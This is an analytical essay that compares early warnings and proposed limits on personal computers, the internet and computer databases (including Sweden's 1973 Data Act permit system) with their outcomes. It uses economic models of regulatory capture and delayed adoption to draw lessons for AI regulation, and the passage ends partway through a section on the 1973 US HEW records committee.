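# Early Warnings and Proposed Limits on Personal Computers and the Internet, Compared with What Happened, and What the Comparison Shows for AI

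## The argument from the internet and how to test it

People who argue about laws for artificial intelligence often cite the history of personal computers and the internet. Opponents of early regulation hold that both technologies flourished because governments left them alone. Supporters hold that governments left them alone for too long, and that the public still suffers from the delay through lost privacy, insecure software and harmful social media. Much of the evidence needed to test these claims exists. Since the 1960s, critics of computing have warned of specific harms, and legislators have proposed or passed specific limits, so each side's fears can be compared with what governments did and what happened next.

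### From mainframes to platforms

Until the mid-1970s, computers were usually mainframes or minicomputers. Companies, universities and government departments bought or rented them and had trained staff run them. IBM dominated the business. The microcomputer made it possible for individuals to own a computer. In 1975 a small firm called MITS brought out the Altair 8800, a $439 kit with a 2-megahertz processor. The Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800* page credits the kit with inspiring Bill Gates and Paul Allen to write a programming language for it. Their company, then called "Micro-Soft", outlived MITS. IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981.

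Networks developed separately, with public money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, recounts in *Birth of the Commercial Internet* that the US Defense Department's ARPANET linked its first four computers in late 1969 and that NSF launched NSFNET in 1986 to connect academics to supercomputers. NSFNET connected about 2,000 computers in its first year and more than 2 million by 1993. It was meant for scholars, and its June 1992 use policy limited it to research and education and called other uses "not acceptable". Commercial networks had got round the restriction by setting up their own exchange in 1991, and by 1995 they had grown so much that NSF closed NSFNET.

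Tim Berners-Lee had meanwhile invented the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN put the software in the public domain on 30 April 1993, according to its page *The birth of the Web*. Platforms came last. These are services on which other people publish, trade or build, such as search engines, social networks and phone operating systems. A few companies came to dominate each kind.

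### The case for leaving inventions alone

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within days Steven Sinofsky, who had run the Windows business at Microsoft, attacked it in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay in the newsletter Hardcore Software. Sinofsky asks readers to imagine that officials in the 1970s had acted on the fears of the day. In one example, people fear that electronic calculators will do arithmetic faster than the best humans and put them out of work, so a regulation caps the speed of a microprocessor or the size of the numbers it can handle. In another, people fear that linked computers will turn into an all-knowing network, so a rule caps the size and speed of packets (the small blocks into which networks divide data) or the number of machines that may connect. In a third, only IBM may build large databases. Everyone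 else must stay under a size limit or accept rules so burdensome that no small company could raise the money to compete, and IBM helps write the rules.

Each of these would be a precautionary rule, meaning a legal limit placed on a technology before the harm it is meant to prevent has been shown to occur at scale. The example is stronger with real figures than in Sinofsky's version. A cap set in 1975 at double the speed of the MITS kit would have outlawed the IBM PC of 1981, which ran at 4.77 megahertz. NSFNET grew a thousandfold in seven years, doubling about every eight months. A cap set in 1986 at a hundred times the network's size would have looked generous, but it would have stopped the network's growth in about 1991, two years before CERN gave the web's software away.

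The other half of the argument is that limits would have hurt start-ups more than incumbents, the firms already established in a market when a rule or a new technology arrives. An incumbent can spare the lawyers and engineers needed to meet a regulator's demands, but a start-up often can't. The result is entrenchment, a lasting gain for the incumbent because rivals are kept out or weakened. The loss would also have been hard to see, because people living with capped processors wouldn't have known which technologies they were missing. One of these is AI, which, as Sinofsky points out, depends on the chips, databases and networks of those decades.

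Sinofsky doesn't object to all regulation. The essay describes the older practice as "We regulated problems we knew about," and even calls for stronger privacy law. But the argument has gaps. Sinofsky says that many people at the time would have welcomed such caps, but the evidence cited is *2001*, *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, not any bill or draft regulation. The essay also confidently guesses that IBM would have been glad of a rule on personal computers, but gives no instance of IBM asking for one. The Biden order was also milder than the imagined caps. Its best-known threshold, 10^26 computing operations used in training a model, determined which developers had to report to the government and did not limit how much computing they could use. The US government did impose one limit of the imagined kind, as Sinofsky acknowledges, when it restricted encryption by key length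 before backing down.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, has since made a scholarly version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Dickinson describes a pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench incumbents and suppress experiments. Dickinson would instead rely on general law, such as contract, fraud and liability for injury, which judges can apply to a new technology case by case. This position is more careful than "no rules" because it accepts that someone harmed by a computer should be able to sue. The dispute is then over whether such general law was enough.

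Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also makes this argument. In *We Must Do Both*, remarks published by the committee, he contrasts President Clinton's "light touch" on the early internet with a heavy-handed Europe. Sinofsky repeated the argument in July 2026 in *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the question.

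### The case that governments waited too long

A few months before Sinofsky wrote, senators had drawn the opposite lesson from the same decades. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing on 16 May 2023, opens with Senator Richard Blumenthal telling colleagues that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and listing predators, toxic content and danger to children as the results. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a witness, said that "We acted too slowly with social media" and that many bad decisions "got locked in".

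This argument depends on lock-in, because a government loses little by waiting if a harm can be undone once it is visible. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that privacy laws arrived long after the social media companies and their business models were established, and that targeted advertising continued despite those laws. Belli's other example is outside researchers' access to internal data, which the platforms began to share voluntarily around 2017 and could withdraw at any time. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

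Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadcast networks, from 2013 to 2017. In *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary for the Brookings Institution, he argues that letting digital companies write the rules for AI would repeat the mistake made with the internet. These companies spent twenty years asking to be left alone, he writes, and the results are invasion of privacy, concentrated markets, manipulation and misinformation. But he agrees with Sinofsky about licences, which tend to strengthen whoever holds them, and compares a federal licence to a moat around a castle.

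The same hearing complicates Sinofsky's account of IBM's role. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the newcomer that had made chatbots famous, suggested licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, instead asked the committee for rules on particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". An old firm can therefore oppose the kind of rule that a young one requests, so the commercial interest behind a proposal has to be checked each time.

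### What the two arguments take for granted

Sinofsky's case depends on four factual claims: that early computing went unregulated, that the fears were wrong, that rules would have favoured the largest firms, and that waiting to regulate did little harm.

The claim about regulation is false as usually stated. Wheeler lists the exceptions in *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* (2026), another Brookings commentary. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T, the telephone monopoly, open its patents to others. IBM began to sell software separately from hardware in 1969, which gave independent software firms a market. Telephone companies had to carry computer traffic on the same terms as any other, and government money paid for the early network. Even Mark Jamison, who wants less regulation, tells part of this story. In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* (2026), he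 finds it ironic that Washington placed restrictions on two companies in 1956, the same year that artificial intelligence got its name.

Part of the claim holds up, though, because nobody needed a permit to write a program or put up a website. *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, an Internet Society publication whose author also wrote a 2000 FCC working paper, describes how the large networks came to exchange traffic with no legal duty to do so, because NSF had set no such rules and the FCC then chose not to regulate internet services. The rules that existed mostly bound monopolists and left newcomers free to build. Sinofsky's imaginary caps would have done the opposite, so a person could consistently dislike the caps and approve of the antitrust cases.

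Officials also made more than one decision when they let business onto the internet. At a 1990 workshop, Stephen Wolff of NSF distinguished "commercialization", which meant letting commercial users and providers use the network, from "privatization", which meant ending the federal role in paying for it. The workshop report is in the RFC Editor's collection of internet technical documents. "Leaving the internet alone" can mean either, and a government can do one without the other.

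Sinofsky's best example of an early fear is job loss. People expected computers to put typists, accountants and bookkeepers out of work immediately, but word processors and spreadsheets instead spread their tasks to far more employees. There were also fears about security and privacy. Microsoft started a security programme called Trustworthy Computing about twenty years after the PC appeared because, by Sinofsky's own account, the PC's failures were by then well known. Each warning needs to be judged separately, because what happened to jobs doesn't show whether the warnings about security and privacy were right.

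Wheeler shares the other side's worry that licences would favour large firms, but the two sides disagree about what happens without rules. Wheeler argues that a handful of companies came to dominate each of search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising under a hands-off policy, so the largest firms may gain either way. The dispute is therefore partly about whether waiting did any harm at all. A 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner calls it "erroneous" to think that the United States made mistakes with the internet that it must not repeat.

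Wheeler, Blumenthal and Belli also have to show that social media did damage, that somebody warned of it while there was time to act, and that a rule legislators could have written then would probably have reduced it.

### Four questions for every case

There is a precedent for settling such disputes case by case. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, examined hazards such as asbestos and lead in petrol. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) set out what the authors asked of each one: when the first plausible warning came, what societies did with the knowledge, and what the pros and cons of acting or not acting were. Computing needs a further question, about money, because both sides make claims about who profits. That gives four:

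1. Was the warning right? The answer depends on what the person predicted, and by when. "Computers threaten privacy" is too vague to be wrong.
2. What did governments do? They may have passed a rule, used an old one, or done nothing, and a rule on paper may have had no enforcement behind it.
3. Did the rule reduce the harm?
4. Who gained commercially, from the rule or from its absence?

The answers sort warnings into types. A missed warning is one that proved right but that nobody acted on in time. A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not happen, for reasons other than any rule adopted against it. The definition excludes harm that a rule prevented because, when a rule was in force, either the warning was wrong or the rule may have worked.

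| | A rule was in force | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| The harm appeared | The rule failed, came too late or only softened the harm | Missed warning |
| The harm did not appear | Harm averted or false alarm | False alarm |

Suppose engineers warn that home computers will spoil television reception, a regulator limits the radio noise computers may emit, and reception stays clear. An opponent of the rule can say the fear was exaggerated, while a supporter can say the rule worked. Both explanations fit the facts, so choosing between them requires knowing what would have happened without the rule. If computers would have emitted little noise anyway, the warning was a false alarm and the rule imposed burdens without any benefit. If they would have disrupted reception, the rule prevented that harm, but people will later cite the clear reception as evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

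No one can observe what would have happened without a rule, but some estimates are better than others. An estimate can draw on a neighbouring country that had no rule, products that the rule exempted, or evidence that the harm was already falling before the rule took effect. Comparisons between countries can mislead when the countries differ in other ways, or when firms build one product to the strictest country's standard and sell it everywhere, so that the country without a rule benefits too.

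A correct warning that went unheeded doesn't prove that a rule would have helped, either. Sinofsky says Microsoft staff used to joke about what would have happened if somebody had forced software makers in 1990 to send out security updates. Few machines were online, testing tools were poor, and installing a patch was "hit-or-miss". The danger was real, but requiring updates then might well have made things worse.

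People disagree about whether false alarms are common. The European Environment Agency's second volume has a chapter on them by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, added to fill an acknowledged gap in the first. Only four of the alleged false alarms they examined were in fact false alarms, according to a review in Irish Environment, and they concluded that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". This is some evidence against Dickinson's view that legislators habitually overreact, but it comes from a project whose other cases were mostly warnings that people had ignored. It also concerns toxic substances and diseases, where laboratory tests can often establish whether something is harmful. Nobody can test a social network or a database that way, so the verdicts on computing will be less certain.

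## How a rule can protect incumbents or prevent harm

Sinofsky guessed that IBM would have welcomed a rule on personal computers, which assumes that a law can cost a firm money and still leave it better off. Economists have described several ways this can happen, each only under certain conditions.

### How a burden turns into an advantage

The simplest way a rule can protect incumbents is through compliance cost, which is what a firm spends to meet the rule. Much of this cost is the same for small and large firms. Suppose a law requires every online service to do audits and record-keeping that cost $2 million a year, and each customer brings in $20 a year after other costs. A service then needs 100,000 customers to cover the cost of compliance. One with 50,000 customers loses $1 million a year, so it closes or never opens. One with 10 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, or 1% of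 its margin.

The rule still costs the big service $2 million, so the service comes out ahead only if it gains at least 100,000 customers because of the rule. If five services with 50,000 customers each shut down, more than 40% of their customers would have to move to the big service for it to gain overall.

Legislators often exempt small firms for this reason, but the exemption can discourage growth. If the duty starts at 100,000 customers, a service with 99,000 earns $1.98 million and pays nothing to comply. Once it passes the threshold, it needs 199,000 customers to earn the same amount after paying for compliance. An owner who doubts that the business can double has a good reason to stay below 100,000.

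Prior approval, a requirement to get permission before building, selling or using something, takes time and money. Unlike an incumbent, a start-up has no income while it waits, so one that spends $200,000 a month needs $3.6 million to get through an eighteen-month review. Some agencies also reject nearly all applicants. George Stigler noted in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. In road haulage, firms were applying for more than 5,000 new certificates a year while the number of licensed carriers fell.

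Requiring approval can protect the public and also favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug law. Proving that a new medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators.

A third way a rule can protect incumbents is by exempting existing products through a grandfather clause. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that such clauses raise the relative costs of new entrants. Suppose a safety rule adds $30 to the cost of each new machine but exempts models already on sale. A newcomer must charge more for a safer machine or earn less on it, while the incumbent goes on selling the old one. The clause may therefore delay the safety improvements the rule was meant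 to bring.

Some firms seek costly rules because the rules raise their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices and takes losses until a rival gives up. Raising a rival's costs requires no losses up front, and it can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it, each producing until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If that extra unit becomes more expensive to make, the small firms produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

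Suppose a mandatory product standard adds $4 a unit to small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the market price rises by $2. The dominant firm then makes $1 more on every unit it was already selling. If buyers would rather go without than pay more, the price barely rises and the dominant firm does not gain. A duty that costs each firm a flat $2 million does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it helps the dominant firm only by driving small firms out or stopping them from starting.

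Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rule or regulator governing it to its own benefit, would explain why legislators pass rules like these. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Few voters will study a proposal that costs each of them a few dollars, whereas the firms concerned have a lot at stake and money for campaigns. Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer limits on competition to a cash subsidy. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year. Refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new firm that opened a refinery.

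To test the idea, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states had set for lorries by the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from the railways. Lorries threatened railways most on short hauls. If railways had shaped the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, and they did. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits on four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more openly, allowing a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it linked two stations and so competed with the train.

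The statistical test is weaker than the Texas example. Carrigan and Coglianese report that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy lorries endangered fewer of them. They add that capture does not explain well what happened after 1971, when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade and passed consumer and environmental laws that industry fought. Stigler's own evidence also includes a rule that favoured small firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Political influence does not always rise with market share, so a claim of capture needs evidence of who asked for a rule and what they got.

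### When it pays to wait

A rule that gives an incumbent more business can still be worth having if it prevents a bad enough harm. Supporters of precaution have a harder time justifying acting before any harm has appeared. A small example shows when acting early makes sense.

Suppose people could use a hypothetical technology for two periods, with a benefit of 10 in each. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does 60 of harm in each period of use. Nobody knows at the start whether it is dangerous, but everybody will know by the end of the first period. Using it in the first period is still worthwhile on average, because the expected value is 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4.

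If people can give the technology up, adopting it now yields 4 in the first period. In the second they keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 13. Waiting yields nothing in the first period and 9 in the second, so adopting now is better by 4.

Now suppose that nobody can give it up after adopting it. Adopting yields 4 twice, for a total of 8, while waiting still yields 9. The delay is now worthwhile, even though the benefit, the harm and the odds haven't changed.

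| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, waiting reveals the danger | 13 | 9 |
| Irreversible, waiting reveals the danger | 8 | 9 |
| Irreversible, waiting reveals nothing | 8 | 4 |

The last row covers a delay during which nobody learns anything. People adopt in the second period with no more information than they had in the first, so the delay's only effect is the loss of one period's use.

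Let b be the benefit, h the harm and p the chance that the technology is dangerous. Adopting is worth (b − ph) + (1 − p)b if it can be reversed and 2(b − ph) if it can't. Waiting is worth (1 − p)b if it reveals the truth and b − ph if it doesn't. Suppose waiting does reveal the truth. Adopting a reversible technology is then worth b − ph more than waiting, so it is better whenever b is greater than ph. With an irreversible technology, waiting is better only if 2ph is greater than (1 + p)b. With the example's values of b and p, the harm has to exceed 55, so the example's harm of 60 is just enough to justify waiting.

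Reversibility and learning are also matters of degree. If a dangerous technology might prove impossible to withdraw, waiting is better over two periods only when the chance of that is above 80%. Over ten periods, adopting an irreversible technology now is worth 40, while waiting one period to learn more is worth 81, and a lock-in risk of about 9% is enough to justify the wait. The threshold falls because the loss from a short delay stays the same while the loss from being stuck grows with every period. Someone proposing a delay therefore needs to explain why the technology would be hard to withdraw, how long people would be stuck with it and what anyone would learn in the meantime.

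The last of these is the hardest for many computing risks, because people learn what goes wrong with a technology mainly by using it. A limited trial can help. If 5% of users adopt irreversibly in the first period and their experience reveals the truth to everyone else, the trial is worth 8.95, compared with 8 for full adoption and 4 for a ban from which nobody learns anything.

### Collingridge's dilemma

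The best-known account of this problem is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling summarize his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car, which was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog, but very hard to change by the time everybody could see it.

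Technology becomes hard to change partly because other things come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds a political reason: groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and resist controls. The argument that social media's bad decisions "got locked in" is a political claim of this kind. A website's code is easy to rewrite, but a business that depends on targeted advertising will fight to keep that advertising.

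Collingridge would not have accepted the 10% in the example above. He thought nobody can give meaningful odds for a new technology, so a regulator who calculates expected values is only guessing. He preferred decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo at little expense. It also helps to keep several technical options open and to build many small units instead of a few huge ones.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies a problem with this advice. Being able to change course costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In the example, a technology that people can withdraw is worth 13 and the best irreversible option is worth 9, so they should pay up to 4 for reversibility. But calculating that sum requires the odds and harms that Collingridge says nobody can know. Croy replies that people are rarely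 completely ignorant of a technology's effects. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. Where people know little, Croy would include some easily corrected designs among those under development, without requiring every design to be easy to correct.

If foresight were impossible, every correct warning about computers would have been luck, and nobody could fairly blame a government for ignoring one.

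### A model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) turned the case for delay into an economic model, with generative AI in mind. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

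A planner acting for society would switch a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the chance of a disaster arriving now (μλ, where μ is the current belief that one is coming at all), times the chance that the sector can't switch back (η), times the value lost if it can't. That value is the old technology's output, lost permanently, plus the damage δ that the new one does beyond what it produces. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

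Faster progress enlarges the right side, because ρ − g_N shrinks as g_N rises. The paper therefore reaches a surprising result: when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, spread more slowly. The damage it could do grows along with its abilities, and rapid growth puts more of the total benefit in the far future, so a short delay loses relatively little of that benefit.

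Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, the first sectors switch after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. After 40 years without a disaster, people would put the chance that one is coming at about 3%, down from 20%.

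The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The damage has to exceed what the technology produces. If it is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The two technologies also start out equally good, so nobody has a reason to switch in the first year. Most important, people are assumed to learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the new technology or none has. The paper defends this as a simplification and accepts that early use might teach people more, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes instead that people learn by developing the technology, and that research can't be undone because people don't forget what they have learned, such as how to build a bomb. Under that assumption, a government that delays the danger also delays what people learn about it.

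Private firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a single tax for all sectors might not. A single tax can slow firms down but can't change which of them switch first, and the sectors that could harm the public most may face the least damage themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", under which low-risk sectors choose freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. However, the model has only one representative firm per sector and no start-ups, so it can show that a delay would reduce harm but not whether a rule would protect incumbents by shutting out new firms.

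### What economy-wide studies have found

If rules generally kept newcomers out, countries or industries with more rules should have fewer new firms. The number of new businesses in the United States has been falling for decades, and regulation is a plausible explanation. In Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes Michael Mandel, who compares rules to pebbles in a stream. One pebble has no effect, but hundreds make a dam, even if each rule was worth having on its own.

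Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested this with RegData, a dataset that uses the text of the US Code of Federal Regulations to measure how much regulation applies to each industry in each year. They compared it with the rates at which new workplaces opened and employers created and cut jobs, and found that the growth of federal regulation could not explain the decline. Other economists disagree and have found a link between regulation and the number of new firms, stronger for small firms than for large ones. The amount of regulation is also a crude measure, because a page that forces a monopolist to share its network counts the same as a page that makes newcomers apply for a licence, though the two should have opposite effects on entry.

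New firms ought to enter an industry when its profits rise, but in the United States they largely stopped doing so after 2000. In the Cato Institute's *The Failure of Free Entry*, a summary of their research, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon report that since 2000 incumbents' profits have regularly risen after large regulatory changes. Small firms did worst where heavy regulation and heavy lobbying went together. They conclude that rising entry costs and regulatory capture explain why entry failed. This fits Stigler, but it is a pattern across industries, not an experiment, and firms in an industry that is already consolidating may lobby more and earn more for the same underlying reason. In the NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, Philippon reports that industries that became more concentrated also became more productive in the 1990s, and that this link turned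 negative in the 2000s. On whether concentration did harm, he writes that "we do not know for sure".

If the fixed-cost argument is right, compliance should take a smaller share of spending at larger firms. Trebbi and Zhang (2022) tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, using data on the jobs at individual American workplaces and the tasks those jobs involve to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on compliance. The average was 1.34%, and later work by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) gave a range of 1.34% to 3.33%, or $239 billion in 2014.

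The share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose with firm size to a peak at around 500 employees and then declined. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that the share for medium-sized firms was 47% higher than for small firms and 18% higher than for large ones, so large firms still spent a share about a quarter higher than small firms did. Fixed costs would explain the fall after the peak. Exemptions for small firms and lighter enforcement against them may explain the rise before it. On this evidence, the most burdened firms are those large enough to lose their exemptions but too small to spread the cost, rather than start-ups. A serious challenger to an incumbent would be roughly that size.

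The measure leaves out work that firms hand to outside lawyers and accountants, though according to a Cato Institute brief by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, this is only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. More seriously, the data cover only existing firms. A start-up that read the rules and gave up has no wage bill to measure, and one still waiting for a licence may have a very small one. Studies of a single rule, such as European privacy law, can sometimes detect these missing firms by comparing the number of entrants before and after the rule.

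## Licences for computer databases

One of Sinofsky's imaginary rules limited who could build a large database. In 1973 Sweden passed a similar law that barred anyone from keeping a computerised file on people without permission from a new inspectorate. An American advisory committee considered the idea the same year and rejected it. Both countries were responding to the warning that large computer files would destroy privacy.

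### The data centre that Congress stopped

The American alarm began with a proposal from economists. In April 1965 a committee led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended that the federal government create a National Data Center to preserve its statistics and open them to researchers. The data were in a poor state for research, according to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history by a Census Bureau author. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and scholars often didn't know what existed. A consultant and then a presidential task force endorsed the plan.

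Congress held hearings on the proposed statistical centre in the summer of 1966. Its supporters played down privacy and couldn't explain how the centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Time magazine called the project a "computerized fact vampire". Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". In August 1968 his subcommittee advised postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

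Gallagher had listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortion by faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and broken promises of confidentiality. All five could arise without a single national centre. A Senate subcommittee surveyed federal agencies in 1966 and found more than three billion records on individuals. Much of the information was irrelevant, and some agencies did not enforce their own confidentiality rules. Stopping the centre left those files where they were. It removed an easy way to link them and made researchers' work harder, but Kraus notes that better technology has since allowed agencies to share and link far more data. Nobody can know whether the centre would have become what Gallagher feared.

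Two books supplied much of the argument. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The law professor Arthur Miller published *The Assault on Privacy* in 1971 and then joined the committee that rejected licensing. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), those who spoke at the hearings of 1966 and 1967 saw government as the main threat.

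### Sweden's permits

In Sweden the threat came from companies as well. Swedish law lets anyone read most official documents, and businesses had used this right to obtain personal data in bulk. In 1967 a member of parliament complained that a company had microfilmed local housing authority records, put them on a computer and offered them for sale. A dispute over the 1970 census then made privacy a national issue. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how the non-socialist parties worried mostly about public registers and the communists about private ones, such as credit files. Parliament adopted the Data Act, which covered both, on 12 April 1973. It was the first national law of its kind and took full effect in July 1974. The law was only partly precautionary, since the sale of personal data had already begun.

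Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people had to apply to the Data Inspection Board. The board considered whether the register might intrude unduly on privacy, based on what information it would hold, where the information came from and what the people listed were likely to think of the register. If the board approved the register, it set the purpose and could add conditions. Changing or extending a register also required permission. Private bodies could not normally keep registers of criminals or the sick. Registers that parliament or the government had set up needed an opinion from the board but not a permit.

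A full application had eleven appendices. For routine files such as payrolls, customer lists and membership lists, the board accepted a short form and simply stamped it, but a backlog soon built up. According to *Delbetaenkning om offentlige registre*, a Danish official report from about 1976, the board received 14,600 cases in the first year, up to the end of June 1975. With 25 staff, it had processed about 4,000 applications, and about 10,000 were waiting. The board judged that 90% of the registers raised no particular privacy problem. The law arose largely from fear of the state, but most of the cases came from private organisations with harmless lists. Only 568, about 4%, came from public authorities, although those authorities held most of the sensitive files on crime, health and welfare.

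The first-year backlog included registers that organisations had built up over a decade, so it doesn't prove that the system was unworkable. New applications were arriving at about 1,700 a year. If that rate had held, staff working at their first-year pace would have cleared the backlog in a little over four years. But the number of computers kept growing, and the government had to relax the law repeatedly.

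| From | Computerised registers of people that needed a permit |
|---|---|
| 1974 | All, except those set up by parliament or the government |
| 1979 | As before, but not plainly harmless ones on equipment such as home computers |
| 1982 | Only especially sensitive ones; keepers of others notified the board and paid a yearly fee for a licence |
| 1995 | Sensitive ones, unless they followed the board's rules for their sector |
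| 1998 | None |

The 1982 reform did not solve the problem, even though only about 1,400 registers had been sensitive in 1975, or roughly 90 for each of the board's 15 case officers. Permit applications went on rising and inspections fell. According to the Swedish Government's *Datainspektionen kompetens effektivitet service* (2002), an official inquiry into the board, this was mainly because computers were spreading through society. Officials also found it hard to separate sensitive files from harmless ones, so they spent much of their time on applications that didn't deserve it. The number of licences for ordinary registers rose from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990.

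In November 1988 the board itself told the government that the permit system had to be questioned. It expected terminals and personal computers to become as common at work as telephones, and believed its advice to organisations did more for privacy than permits did. It asked for clearer duties in the act, penalties for breaking them and rules tailored to each sector. Most of the organisations the government consulted broadly agreed, but the permit system remained for another ten years, an example of how Collingridge's dilemma can apply to rules as well as technologies. One reason for the delay was that most respondents to a later consultation on fully replacing the act wanted to wait for a European directive on personal data (Swedish Government, 1997).

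### Who bore the burden

The exemption for home computers came early enough to spare most hobbyists, but the law applied to individuals again once they used networks. Palme (1998), in *Critical Review of the Swedish Data Act*, complains that the board treated almost any mention of a person on a computer as a register, so an email naming a third party could count as one. The board ordered him to close an electronic bulletin board, then let it continue on condition that nobody discussed politics or religion on it and that messages were deleted after two years. It also refused an author permission to write a book on a computer, but the government overruled it.

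Palme was hostile to the law and had a personal grievance, and his estimate that more than 99% of the internet documents that needed a permit lacked one is a guess. But his claim that people who asked for permission got into difficulties, while those who ignored the law were usually left alone, is still plausible. On that evidence, the permit system of the 1990s penalised people more for being open than for being small.

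There is less evidence on companies. A licence covered any number of ordinary registers, so a club with one membership list needed the same licence as a company with fifty. That is a fixed compliance cost, but there seem to be no figures on firms that closed or stayed away because of it. A yearly fee is also a much smaller obstacle than an eighteen-month review. The backlog could have been more serious for a new business that needed a customer file to operate, but the board's short form was meant for such files.

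There is also no sign that large firms asked for the act. Ilshammar found that the private sector took very little interest while the committee was drafting it. The main conflict was inside the state. Statistics Sweden, which depended on personal registers and sold data from them, had an expert on the committee and won compromises. Public agencies could go on expanding their registers under the new law, so they arguably gained the most, but it also cost them money. In the first year, Statistics Sweden spent about 4 million kronor in extra wages answering some 30,000 people who asked to see their own records, more than the inspectorate's whole 1975/76 budget of 3.4 million. That cost came from the right of access, which the American committee also wanted.

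### The American answer

The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had set up its committee in 1972, and Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation became its chairman. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, appeared in 1973. Most members felt no urgency about the subject at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses and reading the reports of similar commissions abroad, including the Swedish commission whose work led to the Data Act.

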